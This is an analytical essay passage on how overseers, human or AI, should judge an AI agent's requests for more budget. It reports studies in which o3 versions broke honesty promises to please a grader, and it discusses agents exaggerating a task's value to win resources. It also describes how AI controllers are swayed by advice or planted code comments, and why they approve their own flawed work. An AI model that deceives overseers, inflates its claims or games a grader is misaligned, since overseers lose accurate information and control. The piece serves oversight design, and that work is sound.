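An agent may also have learned during training to exaggerate. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's output, and the model may learn to aim for a high score instead of doing what its developers wanted. A model that aims for the score is hard to tell apart from one that does what its developers wanted as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour.

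Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in one training run, before any safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They trained a second copy of each on documents with these preferences reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task it could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.

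The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the model had become much more sensitive during training to what it believed the grader rewarded. Without any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing.

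The models in this experiment did not ask for a bigger budget, and they had not gone through the safety training that released models get. But an agent about to run out of money is in a similar position, because promising a high value improves its chance of finishing the task. Reading the agent's reasoning may not be enough to catch an inflated promise. In other tests by Højmark and colleagues, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of runs but acted to please it in 39% to 42%.

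Companies could cause the same problem by accident. If a team keeps the instructions that get its agents' requests approved and drops the others, it will gradually favour whatever wording persuades the overseer, whether or not the claims are true.

#### Whether most goals call for more resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have argued more broadly that a capable AI will probably try to acquire resources whatever it ultimately wants, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more of them. This idea is known as instrumental convergence. If they are right, an AI could want more compute without any particular flaw in its training.

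In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with their plans, but most people sensibly don't try to become billionaires, because it would take too much time and they would probably fail. An AI whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery if it gathered resources first.

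Gallow then models an AI whose desires are chosen at random. It is equally likely to prefer either of two options. With more options or a series of decisions, the AI somewhat favours choices that leave less to chance, that keep its desires as they are, and that give it more choices later. Gallow finds no general tendency to acquire resources.

The objection has less force for budget requests. Asking takes an agent almost no effort, unlike becoming a billionaire. An agent also can't make further choices once its run ends at the cap, so an extension fits the third of Gallow's tendencies, which he says can overlap with acquiring resources in particular cases. And developers train agents to finish tasks, so their goals aren't random. This gives an agent a reason to exaggerate the value of an extension when its own task is at stake, but it doesn't show that the agent would want money for anything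 else.

### Enormous promises with tiny chances

If an AI requests $4,000 and promises $40 billion in return, the request would break even with a one in ten million chance of success, which is far too small for an overseer to judge.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents this problem as a story. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with ten times the 10 livres inside. Pascal thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that he would. The mugger then offers 2,000 times as much, and Pascal answers that he is far less likely to keep such a large promise.

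The mugger claims magical powers and offers Pascal extra days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion days, which gives the offer an expected value of 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

A larger promise is worth more only if its chance of coming true falls more slowly than the promise grows. If a promise 100 times as large is 1,000 times less likely to come true, it is worth a tenth as much on average. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a penalty of this kind, which lowers the probability assigned to larger promises. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who first posed the problem of that name, objected that the penalty could rule out claims that are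 probable enough to take seriously.

In Russell (2022), *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own calculations of expected value. The shrinkage formula is one way to do that, but the result depends on how the errors grow with the claim. Suppose the pipeline agent had promised $400,000. If its errors still had a standard deviation of $15,000, the corrected value would be about $133,500. If the standard deviation had grown in proportion to the claim, to $150,000, the corrected value would be $16,700. That is less than the $22,700 for the original promise, so raising the promise tenfold would have weakened the agent's case.

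#### Whether to set a cap

An overseer could instead cap the value it counts for any request. Suppose the company sets the cap at $200,000, the value of the most valuable task its agents have ever finished. A $4,000 request then always needs at least a 2% chance of success to be worth approving, and a 2% chance is easier to judge than one in ten million. Agents also gain nothing by promising more than $200,000.

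A cap will sometimes make the overseer refuse a very good request. A 1% chance of a real $10 million is worth $100,000 on average, but under this cap the overseer would count it as $2,000 and turn down the $4,000 request. Small chances of large results are also common in ordinary life. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares them to voting, which many people consider worthwhile although one vote almost never decides an election.

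For most companies, the best compromise is probably to investigate any claim that exceeds the cap. The overseer counts the $10 million claim as $200,000 until someone other than the agent has checked where the number came from. Spending a few hundred dollars on that check would be a better first step than paying or refusing the $4,000. If the claim is based on a measured bill or a signed order, the overseer can raise the value.

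### Making the claims more accurate

The most useful remedy is for the company to record what the agent promised and what the result was worth when each task ends, and to use those records to set *w* for the next request. An agent whose claims are wildly inaccurate then has less influence on the decision, and if an agent always adds $10,000, the overseer subtracts it. The company may need to use the first month's savings as a proxy for the full year's, much as transport researchers use first-year traffic, because it may replace the model before the year ends.

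The company can also score stated chances of success. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated chance and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. An agent gets its best expected score by stating the chance it believes. If it believes it has a 38% chance and says so, its expected score is about 0.24. If it says 80% instead, its expected score is about 0.41. Scoring encourages honesty only if the agent cares more about its score than about getting the money.

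Scoring may work well on a model that adjusts its behavior to its grader, since o3's late version mostly kept its promise when it believed honesty was rewarded. But the same result suggests that such a model might exaggerate again when it expects no one to check.

Flyvbjerg and Bester also want forecasters to lose something when they are badly wrong. They point to lawsuits over Sydney's Lane Cove tunnel, which went bankrupt after drawing less than half the forecast traffic. An agent has no money to lose, but the firm that sells its services does. If the company pays that firm for a working pipeline instead of for tokens, the firm loses money when the agent doesn't deliver the pipeline it promised.

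When the company runs the agent itself, it can tie each payment to a deliverable that tests the promised value. For example, it might pay $500 for a trial on a tenth of the data and measure the savings on the actual bill. The deliverable has to be close to what the company wants, because an agent paid for passing a speed test might produce a pipeline that is fast only in the test.

Finally, someone other than the requester should set the value. The company's finance staff may know that the pipeline costs $3,000 a month to run, so it can't save $40,000 in a year when the whole annual bill is $36,000. They should make their estimate before they see the agent's number, which might otherwise influence them, and preferably before the work begins. If the agent later asks for more money and says that the pipeline is now worth $60,000, the overseer can ask what it has learned about the company's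 bills since then.

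## Why do people keep funding work that is failing?

An overseer can have good estimates of the cost, the chance of success and the value, and still approve a request that those estimates don't support. Whoever decides on an extension has often approved the original budget, and may have told colleagues that the project would work. Psychologists use the term escalation of commitment for continuing to invest in a course of action after evidence that it is failing. They have proposed several causes over the past 50 years, and the evidence for some is weaker than their fame suggests.

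### Defending an earlier choice

In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to play a financial executive at a company in decline. After reading ten years of sales and profit figures, each student gave $10 million of extra research money to one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. The students then read the figures for the next five years. For half of them, the chosen division had returned to profit while the other had lost more money, and for the rest it was the other way round. Finally, each student divided another $20 million between the divisions in any proportion.

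Staw also varied who made the first choice. Some students made it themselves, and others read that somebody else had made it.

*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students who had chosen a division themselves put 64.8% of the new money, about $13 million, into it after bad results and 46.0% after good ones. The gap was smaller among students who had inherited the choice. Staw concluded that people who feel responsible for a failure spend more on it to show that they were right, which psychologists call self-justification.

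An agent's request could trigger this effect by reminding the overseer of an earlier decision. "The approach you approved in March needs another $4,000" contains no information about the chance of success, but it makes refusing feel like admitting a mistake. Biased reading of the evidence may also contribute. In later experiments, people who had started a project interpreted information about it in a way that favoured reinvesting, and this bias accounted for part of the extra money they put in. An overseer who approved the pipeline might read the agent's log more favourably than a colleague who had not.

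Even taken at face value, Staw's result shows that the students who felt responsible decided differently, but not that they decided worse. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, the students had too little information to work out which division would earn more from the $20 million. A struggling division might be a poor business, or it might be where more research would help most.

### Whether the result holds up

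Armstrong and colleagues obtained Staw's materials and changed the investment from research to advertising or product design. All 365 participants made the first choice themselves, because escalation should be strongest in that case. Some saw five years of results and others saw five quarters, to test whether people persist because they think the money hasn't had time to work.

| Investment and participants | Results shown | Share reinvested after bad results | Share reinvested after good results |
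|---|---|---|---|
| Research, Staw's students | Yearly | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Advertising, MBA students | Yearly | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Advertising, undergraduates | Yearly | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| Advertising, undergraduates | Quarterly | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| Advertising, New Zealand undergraduates | Yearly | 49.8% | 50.4% |
| Advertising, New Zealand undergraduates | Quarterly | 58.1% | 54.2% |
| Product design, New Zealand undergraduates | Yearly | 45.8% | 48.5% |
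| Product design, New Zealand undergraduates | Quarterly | 47.5% | 56.3% |

In five of the seven new comparisons, people reinvested less after bad results. Some of the groups had fewer than 20 members, so a single comparison means little, but on average people reinvested 54.1% after bad results and 55.2% after good ones. Staw had found that people reinvested almost 19 percentage points more after bad results.

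Other attempts to reproduce Staw's result have also had trouble. Singer and Singer (1986) tested the condition in which Staw's students had escalated most, where their own choice had turned out badly, and found no escalation. Armstrong and colleagues put the average reinvestment in the Singers' work at 46%.

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in the *Economics and Business Review*, repeated all four of Staw's conditions in Polish with 365 people, about 50% more than he had. Participants gave more money to a project that had done well, and it made no measurable difference whether they had chosen the project themselves. Białek and colleagues left out one step, in which Staw's students briefly explained their first choice. Writing down a reason for a choice might make people feel more committed to that choice, so this wasn't quite the same test.

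Some of the evidence is more favorable. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the Polish study as a failure and a 2022 study as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), which tested 257 students, found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but neither was necessary.

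*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) combined decades of research and found that people do escalate more when they were responsible for the first decision. A review like this can overstate an effect, though, if researchers publish only the experiments that worked. The effect of responsibility is probably real in some settings, but it isn't reliable enough for a company to assume that someone new will make a better decision about the pipeline.

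### Money already spent

A simpler explanation is that people hate to waste money, even if someone else decided to spend it. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running an airline that had invested $10 million developing a plane that conventional radar couldn't detect. With the project 90% complete, a rival began selling a plane that was faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10% of the money. Only 10 of 60 other students said they would spend $1 million to start developing such a plane from scratch.

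Arkes and Blumer worried that a $1 million plane sounded cheap and inferior, so they asked another group about starting a $10 million plane, and again 10 of 60 said yes. But this new group would have had to pay the full $10 million, while the students with the half-built plane could get a $10 million plane for about $1 million more. No group was asked to pay about $1 million for a $10 million plane without having already spent money on it. Some of the 41 may have noticed that their remaining cost was low, which is what they should have considered.

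The study's ski-trip question has a similar problem. Students imagined that they had paid $100 for a weekend in Michigan and $50 for one in Wisconsin, and then discovered that the two trips clashed. They expected to enjoy Wisconsin more, but 33 of 61 (54%) chose Michigan. In a later experiment in the same paper, students imagined winning both trips for free, and 44 of 86 (51%) still chose the $100 trip. The shares are so close that many students may have chosen the $100 trip because they assumed a more expensive trip would be better, not to honour a sunk cost.

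The theatre experiment is much cleaner because the price people paid was the only systematic difference between the groups. The ticket seller at Ohio University randomly charged buyers either the full $15 or a price discounted by $2 or $7 for season tickets to the same plays. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used 4.1 tickets on average, and both discount groups used about 3.3. The gap disappeared in the second half of the season, and the analysis covered only 54 people, so this is good evidence that the effect exists but not that it is large or lasting.

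Later work mostly agrees that the sunk cost effect exists. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* combined 20 experiments and found a large effect, which was stronger for IT projects. That should worry anyone who oversees coding agents. However, Białek and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same people showed the effect in imaginary scenarios but the reverse in a task that measured their behaviour. Experiments that use imaginary projects may therefore overstate the effect.

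An agent could trigger this bias by writing that stopping now would waste the $10,000. Even an overseer who knows that the money is gone either way can be affected, because the bias can also distort the estimates used in a correct calculation. When Arkes and Blumer asked students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success, those who had already invested in it said 41% on average, and those who hadn't said 34%. The $10,000 should lower the overseer's estimate of the pipeline's chance of success, but it may raise that estimate instead.

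### Being almost finished

In the aircraft problem, the company had spent 90% of the money and completed 90% of the work, so either could have persuaded students to continue. Donald Conlon and Howard Garland varied the two separately in experiments published in 1993. People's willingness to continue depended on how complete the project was, and the amount already spent had little effect once the researchers accounted for that. Some of what earlier researchers called a sunk cost effect was probably a desire to finish the project.

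The wish to finish is often sensible. If a project is almost finished, it needs little more funding and will soon deliver its benefits. Being nearly done is therefore a better reason to continue than having already spent a lot. This also makes it a more useful false claim for an agent seeking resources.

An overseer needs to know what an agent means by "almost done." The agent might have completed nine of the ten steps in its plan while the tenth, making the pipeline fast, is the only one the company cares about. The overseer can also check the claim against the amount requested. If $10,000 has paid for 90% of the pipeline at a steady rate, the rest should cost about $1,100. An agent that asks for $4,000 is implying either that it is 71% done or that the last part is unusually expensive, and it should explain which.

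People also keep funding failing work because they fear quitting just before it succeeds. *The Role of Anticipated Regret in Escalation of Commitment* describes four studies in which people committed more to a failing course of action when they expected to regret withdrawing, even after the researchers accounted for personal responsibility. A request might encourage this fear by describing a breakthrough as one run away. The overseer should check how often earlier runs ended with the same promise.

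### Pressure and persuasion

Other people can also make stopping difficult. In a 1979 experiment by Frederick Fox and Staw, participants played administrators, and those in the most precarious position stuck more firmly to a failing policy. Sleesman and colleagues found mixed evidence for social causes. Belonging to a close group was associated with sticking more to a failing course, but having others evaluate or resist a decision made little difference.

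An AI agent has no colleagues of its own, but it can put social pressure on an overseer by mentioning the overseer's colleagues. If the agent says the finance team has already planned around the savings, for example, refusing its request becomes awkward. The overseer should count any money the team really would lose by changing its plans, but not the awkwardness of refusing.

The person asking for money can also affect the funder's confidence. Schwenk's *The Manipulation of Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in the Creation of Commitment* (1985) describes how executives win support by telling vivid stories, supplying a lot of detail and appearing to be in control. One example is John DeLorean, whose sports car company attracted hundreds of millions of dollars in loans and then failed. Investors explained their decisions by citing DeLorean's personal qualities. Few mentioned that no new company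 had successfully entered the American car market since Walter Chrysler's in 1924.

Detail can raise confidence without improving judgement. Schwenk cites a study in which psychologists and psychology students became much more confident in a diagnosis as they read more about the case, although their accuracy did not increase significantly. An agent can produce a ten-page account of every bug it fixed for a few cents, and the overseer may be impressed without learning anything about how much more the task will require. Overseers would do better to check the record of similar tasks before reading the agent's account.

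### Evidence from real decisions

The experiments mostly used students and imaginary money, so researchers have also looked for escalation in companies. In 1965 the Long Island Lighting Company set out to build a nuclear power plant at Shoreham, New York, for about $70 million. *Vicarious Entrapment* puts the final cost at over $6 billion, more than 80 times the estimate, and the plant never operated commercially.

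Jerry Ross and Staw studied the Shoreham plant in detail and argued that the reasons for continuing changed over time. At first the plant looked like a good investment. Later the managers had reputations to protect, and by the end the company had put so much money into the plant that abandoning it threatened the company. This is a plausible account of how a project can outlive its original justification. But researchers chose Shoreham because it ended badly, and plants that recovered from similar trouble don't become case studies. As with HS2, many of the later approvals may also have been reasonable when the company made them.

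In 1997 Barry Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput published a study of 132 California banks over nine years. After senior managers left, banks set aside more money for bad loans and wrote more of them off, as one would expect if the old managers had been defending their own lending. But new managers also have a motive to recognize losses early, because they can blame them on their predecessors and take credit for the recovery. The study is therefore good evidence that changing the decision-maker changes the decision, but weaker evidence that the old managers were defending their own loans.

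Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein studied 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002, comparing small companies that had never brought a drug to market with large established ones. The small companies were more likely to move a drug from the first phase of human trials to the second, but their drugs had less promising results in the second phase and were less likely to win approval. The pattern was strongest among small companies with plenty of cash.

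Guedj and Scharfstein think that managers with only one promising drug are reluctant to give it up because their company may have no future without it, whereas a large company can move its staff to another drug. This can happen without any psychological bias, since continuing may be good for the managers and bad only for the shareholders. A team whose reputation depends on one AI agent is in a similar position, as is a supplier that sells the agent's services, so neither should have the final say on whether the agent gets more money.

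Professional basketball offers another test, because performance is easy to measure. In 1995 Staw and Ha Hoang reported that American teams gave more playing time to players they had picked early in the annual draft, even when later picks were playing equally well. Camerer and Weber (1998), in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, objected that an early pick may still be the better prospect for reasons that recent statistics don't capture. When they allowed for such explanations, the effect was smaller and faded sooner, but it didn't disappear. Of these studies, theirs is the most convincing evidence that experienced people with good data can overvalue an earlier choice. It also suggests that researchers who ignore rational explanations will overestimate the bias.

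### When persistence makes sense

Michael Bowen made the general version of this objection in 1987. He argued that people in many escalation studies face a dilemma and have not made an error, because the feedback is too ambiguous to show whether the project is failing. Bad early results could mean that an idea is poor, or that it needs more money or more time. *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon* (Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, 1988) describes a computer model of repeated funding decisions in which spending went past the point where it paid off, although the simulated decision-maker never made an error.

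A laboratory experiment supports Bowen. Participants made several decisions about funding the marketing of a software product. When all the later results were bad, they increased their funding if the early feedback had been ambiguous, but not if it had been clear. Giving people a standard for judging the results reduced this escalation.

Some projects also become more likely to succeed the longer they continue. Someone who has waited 20 minutes for a bus may be right to keep waiting, because the bus is probably closer than it was. An agent that has just finished its preparations may also be right to continue. An overseer who treated every long run as escalation would stop some of these runs just when they had become more likely to succeed.

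*Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) gives three more reasons. Past spending can carry information about a project's prospects. A reputation for finishing things can be valuable. And a company that has used up most of its money may be unable to afford an alternative, which makes continuing more attractive than it would be for a richer company. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) supports the point about reputation. People trusted decision-makers who escalated, and those decision-makers proved more trustworthy.

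These arguments are strong for people, but some are weaker when the requester is an AI agent. Human researchers may refuse to join risky projects if their employer often cancels such projects. An agent will start the next task just as readily after a cancellation, and the company can usually save the agent's files. Reputation still matters if customers or staff are relying on the result, because they may stop cooperating with a company that breaks its promises.

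Ambiguity is still a good reason to continue, but the company can often reduce it. Running the half-finished pipeline on a small sample of data might cost $100 and show whether it has become any faster. If the overseer could run this test but approves $4,000 without it, ambiguity is a weak excuse.

### Making it easier to stop

Staw and Ross recommended two remedies that follow from the theory of self-justification. A company could give later decisions to someone who hadn't made the first one, or it could reassure managers that a decision can be reasonable and still turn out badly. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested both on 123 employees of an engineering firm. The employees read that the firm had spent $60,000 of a $100,000 allowance trying to win a sale that would probably go to a competitor. They could stop, or spend the remaining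 $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering the full $100,000.

Unlike Staw's problem, this one has a right answer, which is not to spend the money. A 20% chance of $100,000 is worth $20,000 on average, but it costs $40,000. Half the employees read that they had authorised the spending themselves, and the other half read that a predecessor had. Separating the two decisions reduced commitment only under certain conditions, and the reassurance did not reduce it.

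Changing the decision-maker may not help, because the new one may inherit the old one's commitment to the project. *Vicarious Entrapment* reports experiments in which people who felt connected to the original decision-maker invested more in that person's failing project. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt also examined whether a change of responsibility helps, in the 2022 replication that FORRT lists as mixed. If a company wants a fresh judgement on the pipeline, a close colleague of the person who approved it may be a poor choice.

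Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several remedies directly, and three of them reduced commitment to a losing choice:

- setting a minimum result in advance, with a change of policy if the project missed it;
- judging people by how they made the decision and not by how it turned out;
- making a bad outcome less threatening to the person responsible.

The last of these is the least certain, because it conflicts with what Dunegan and colleagues found among the engineers. Setting a minimum has the most support, because it also fits the finding that people escalate less when they have a standard for judging results. Before approving anything, the company could require the agent to cut the pipeline's running time by a fifth within the first $5,000. If the agent missed that target, the overseer would have to justify continuing the project instead of looking for a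 reason to stop it.

The company could also easily judge the process by reviewing a sample of decisions to see whether the overseer checked the remaining cost, looked at similar tasks and considered alternatives. An overseer who did all three would not be blamed if the run failed. The request form should have a separate line for alternatives, because Sleesman and colleagues found that people escalate less when they have information about other uses for the money.

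Teaching people about sunk costs seems to help less. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to 61 economics students who had studied sunk costs that term, and 33% chose the expensive trip, compared with 36% of psychology students who had never taken economics. The comparison is weak because the question may not measure the bias well, but it gives no sign that knowing the principle is enough to avoid the bias.

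A strict budget is the most obvious remedy, but it can make people quit too early. Chip Heath found in 1995 that people set a mental budget for a project, track their spending, and tend to quit when the budget runs out, even when spending more would be worthwhile. They kept funding failing projects mainly when they hadn't set a budget or when expenses were hard to track. Branden Jenkins's automatically refilled wallet had both problems.

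An overseer who relies on the original $10,000 limit for the pipeline could make the error Heath described. If the finished pipeline is worth $22,700 and another $4,000 gives a 38% chance of finishing it, refusing the request gives up about $4,600 on average. When spending reaches the limit, the overseer should decide again, using the remaining cost and what the run has revealed.

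## Can a second AI decide on the request?

An AI overseer can answer within seconds when an agent runs out of money at midnight. It also has no career to protect or earlier approval to defend. But it's useful only if it can tell which runs should get more money.

*Coding agents ignore their own budgets*, published by Ramp in 2026, is the closest test of this. Ramp sells software for controlling business spending, so it has an interest in the article's conclusion that companies need outside controls on their agents. Ramp says it repeated the work with other models, wordings and payoffs, but it doesn't give the figures for those repeats.

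### Leaving the decision to the agent

Ramp had GPT-5.4 attempt software repairs from SWE-bench Verified with a budget of 50,000 tokens per repair. It showed the agent a running count of the tokens used and left, and warned that going over the limit would end the run and fail the task. In more than 14,000 messages from several families of models, no agent mentioned the budget. Token use and success rates barely changed, even when Ramp told the agent that its score would fall as it used more tokens.

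Ramp then added a tool for requesting more budget, but the agent didn't call it once in over 5,000 turns. An overseer who waits for a request may never get one, and the run will stop at its cap. This is another reason to have the software prompt the agent to estimate its chances of success before the money runs out.

Next, Ramp made the agent choose between extending its own budget and ending the run when it reached its budget limit. The agent approved the extension 97% of the time when the instructions treated approval as the default, and 79% of the time when they presented the two options neutrally. Ramp doesn't report how many of these runs would have succeeded, so the rates don't show how many approvals were mistakes. But an 18-point change from wording alone is a bad sign, and the agent had little reason to refuse, since refusing meant failing its task.

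Asking a model about work it has just done is also a problem. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions in two ways. In one, a user presented the action in a new conversation. In the other, the model rated the action in the same conversation where it had produced it, or appeared to have.

In one test on software repairs, ratings made in a new conversation ranked a working repair above a failing one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its repair in the next turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the repair in a single reply. Ratings made in the same conversation were higher, mostly for repairs that didn't work. In another setting, a model was five times as likely to approve code containing a planted security flaw when the code appeared as its own earlier output.

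Telling a model that it had written the code usually made a difference of less than half a point on a ten-point scale. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias. The bias came mostly from the layout of the conversation, so an overseer can avoid most of it by copying the work into a new conversation. Even a fresh copy of the same model would do better than the agent that did the work, although it may still miss the same problems.

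When models rated repairs written by other models, the follow-up format and a new conversation both scored 99%. A company that tested its judge on a stored set of other models' work would miss the bias and think the judge was nearly perfect. The experiments used short tasks, and nobody has measured how large the bias is after a run of several hours.

### How well a separate controller did

Ramp froze the agent at its limit and let a second model, called the controller, decide on the request. The controller received the task, the tokens used, the files changed, the tests run and the commands executed, but not the agent's own assessment of its progress.

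Ramp scored each decision so that the right answer would be clear. An approval earned 1 point if the run succeeded and nothing if it failed, while a refusal always earned half a point. If the chance of success is *p*, approving earns *p* on average, so the controller should approve only when *p* is above 1/2. This is the break-even rule for a request that costs half of what success is worth.

The test set contained 100 runs that had reached the limit. Half would have succeeded with more budget and half would have failed, so a controller that always approved, always refused or flipped a coin would be right about 50% of the time. The table shows how often six models made the right decision when given different kinds of information.

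| Controller | Evidence from the run only | Also told that about half succeed | Also told the true chance | Also given right advice | Also given wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56% | 52% | 100% | 98% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 56% | 100% | 84% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 58% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 60% | 100% | 98% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 62% | 100% | 64% | 52% |
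| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67% | 61% | 100% | 90% | 34% |

With 100 tasks, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%. Only Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 clearly beat that range using the evidence alone.

Ramp writes that four of the six models approved "in almost every case", which doesn't fit its own results. GPT-5.4, for example, approved 58% of the runs that would succeed and 60% of those that would fail, or 59% overall. By the same calculation, every model approved between 53% and 59% of the requests. The weak controllers approved slightly too often, but their main problem was that they couldn't tell which runs would succeed.

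The decision may be difficult partly because 50,000 tokens is very early in a software repair. When Opus 4.7 refused one request, it noted that the agent had changed only one file and hadn't run any tests. In the study of restarts, outcomes were similarly hard to predict after 20,000 tokens, and successful and failed runs became easier to tell apart later. A controller that looked at the pipeline after $10,000 of work would have more evidence.

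The perfect scores in the fourth column show that all six models could apply the rule once they had the right probability, but not that any of them could estimate it. Telling the controllers that about half of such runs succeed didn't help, and couldn't have, because approving and refusing are worth the same at exactly 50%. A company's own records will usually be more informative than that figure but less informative than the true chance. Ramp didn't test anything in between, such as a record showing that 20% of similar extensions had succeeded.

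#### Accuracy and money

A controller can be right more often than chance and still earn a company less than approving every request would. Opus 4.7 approved 36 of the 50 runs that would succeed and 19 of the 50 that would fail. Suppose a company made the same decisions on 100 requests like the pipeline's, each for $4,000, with a finished result worth the corrected $22,700. The 36 successes would bring in $817,200 and the 55 approvals would cost $220,000, for a gain of about $597,000, compared with $735,000 from approving all 100 requests.

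The controller does worse here because a wrong refusal costs far more than a wrong approval. If each extension cost the $10,400 estimated from the company's records, the controller would gain about $245,000, compared with $95,000 from approving everything. In a set where half the requests would succeed, the controller's decisions beat both approving and refusing every request only if the chance of success needed to break even is between about 31% and 65%.

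A controller given the pipeline's break-even chance of 18% would presumably approve more often. The company should therefore give the controller the break-even chance for each request instead of a fixed 1/2, and judge it by how much money its decisions gain or lose.

### How easily advice changes the decision

The most worrying results are in the last two columns of the table. Ramp added a short recommendation from "a colleague", which was always right in one version and always wrong in the other. GPT-5.4 Mini followed the advice 98% of the time when it was right and 94% of the time when it was wrong, so it was hardly judging the run. Opus 4.7 was more selective, following 90% of the right advice and 66% of the wrong advice. Warning the controllers that the advice might be wrong helped only slightly.

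In one example from Ramp, the colleague recommended refusing a request for a repair that would have succeeded. Opus 4.6 approved it anyway, because the agent had already written a fix, run its own checks successfully, and only needed to run the full tests. Opus 4.7 judged the odds to be even and followed the colleague's recommendation. Opus 4.6 was the only model whose decisions barely changed with advice, although Ramp partly attributes this to its habit of approving.

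Advice from an accurate enough adviser could still help. If the two columns can be averaged, Opus 4.7 does better with advice than without it once the adviser is right more than 59% of the time. Above 77%, the company would do better to follow the adviser and drop the controller.

An agent that requests more resources is always advising approval, so if half of all extensions fail, its advice is wrong half the time. Its explanation is also longer and more specific than the one-line recommendations Ramp used, so it may well be more persuasive.

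Hiding the request from the controller may not be enough, because the agent also writes much of the evidence. If the agent writes in a code comment that only one small step remains, the comment could sway the controller as a colleague's recommendation would. Khullar and colleagues produced their insecure repairs by planting instructions in code comments, so text in the files a model reads can influence it. Giving the controller test results and measurements would be safer than letting it browse everything the agent has written.

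### Whether an AI judge escalates

A controller that decides on several requests for the same task will soon have earlier approvals of its own. Language models learn from human writing, so they might have picked up the human tendency to keep putting resources into a failing choice.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's investment task to OpenAI's o4-mini. When a division the model had chosen did badly, the model gave it an average of $4.65 million of the next $20 million, compared with about $13 million from Staw's students. When the model had inherited someone else's choice, it gave the failing division slightly more, $5.18 million. When the division had done well, the model gave it about $14 million, whether the earlier choice was its own or inherited.

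So o4-mini on its own showed no sign of defending its earlier choice. This doesn't prove that it invested well, since Staw's task has no clearly right answer. The model may also have recognised a famous experiment from its training data.

In another part of the study, o4-mini advised a vice-president who had made the original investment. After bad results, it never supported a plan to reinvest in the same division in 500 trials, but it also supported only 12.6% of the plans to move the money elsewhere. Its avoidance of escalation is therefore weak evidence of good judgement, because it rejected nearly every plan.

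#### Two models in discussion

The results changed when two copies of the model discussed the decision over three rounds of messages, after their division had done badly. When one copy was a vice-president and the other only an adviser, the pair escalated in 46.2% of trials. When they were equal partners, they escalated in 99.2% (249 of 251).

If this is right, adding a second controller and asking the two to agree could make decisions much worse. But there are reasons for caution. The paper reports that one division's average share of money was 46.2% in one group and 99.2% in the other, but 48.7% overall. That is impossible because the groups were almost equal in size. The paper also measured escalation by the share of money for single models and by the share of trials for pairs, so the size of the change is unclear. All the results come from one model released in April 2025.

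Even so, the risk is easy to avoid. A company that wants two AI opinions can collect them separately and compare them, without letting the AIs discuss the request.

#### A role with a personal stake

Barkett and colleagues' last study produced the most dramatic result and is the hardest to interpret. They told o4-mini that it was a finance executive who had championed one division for over two decades, and that this division was now declining while another was improving. The executive's stock options depended on the failing division, and he or she also faced a divorce, a child's college fees and the loss of the job. In 2,000 trials, the model gave the failing division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget.

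Barkett and colleagues treat this as escalation of commitment. But an executive with those stock options has a selfish reason to support the division, whatever happened in the past, so the model may simply have played the part well. The study can't separate the two explanations because it compared the result only with an even split, not with a group in which the executive had the same history but no financial stake.

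The practical advice is the same under either explanation. Developers often begin a model's instructions by giving it a role. They shouldn't give a controller a role that would benefit from approval, such as the manager responsible for delivering the pipeline.

Telling a controller to guard against bias may not help. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such instructions on three older models. Accuracy fell by 4.4% on a group of judgement problems that included sunk costs, although the same approach reduced other biases, such as a preference for whichever option came first. It is more reliable not to tell the controller about the $10,000 already spent, unless it needs the figure to look up similar runs.

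### Judging work that has no test

Ramp's controllers at least had a clear target, because a software repair either passes its tests or fails. An agent might instead request money to pursue a research idea whose value nobody can check for months.

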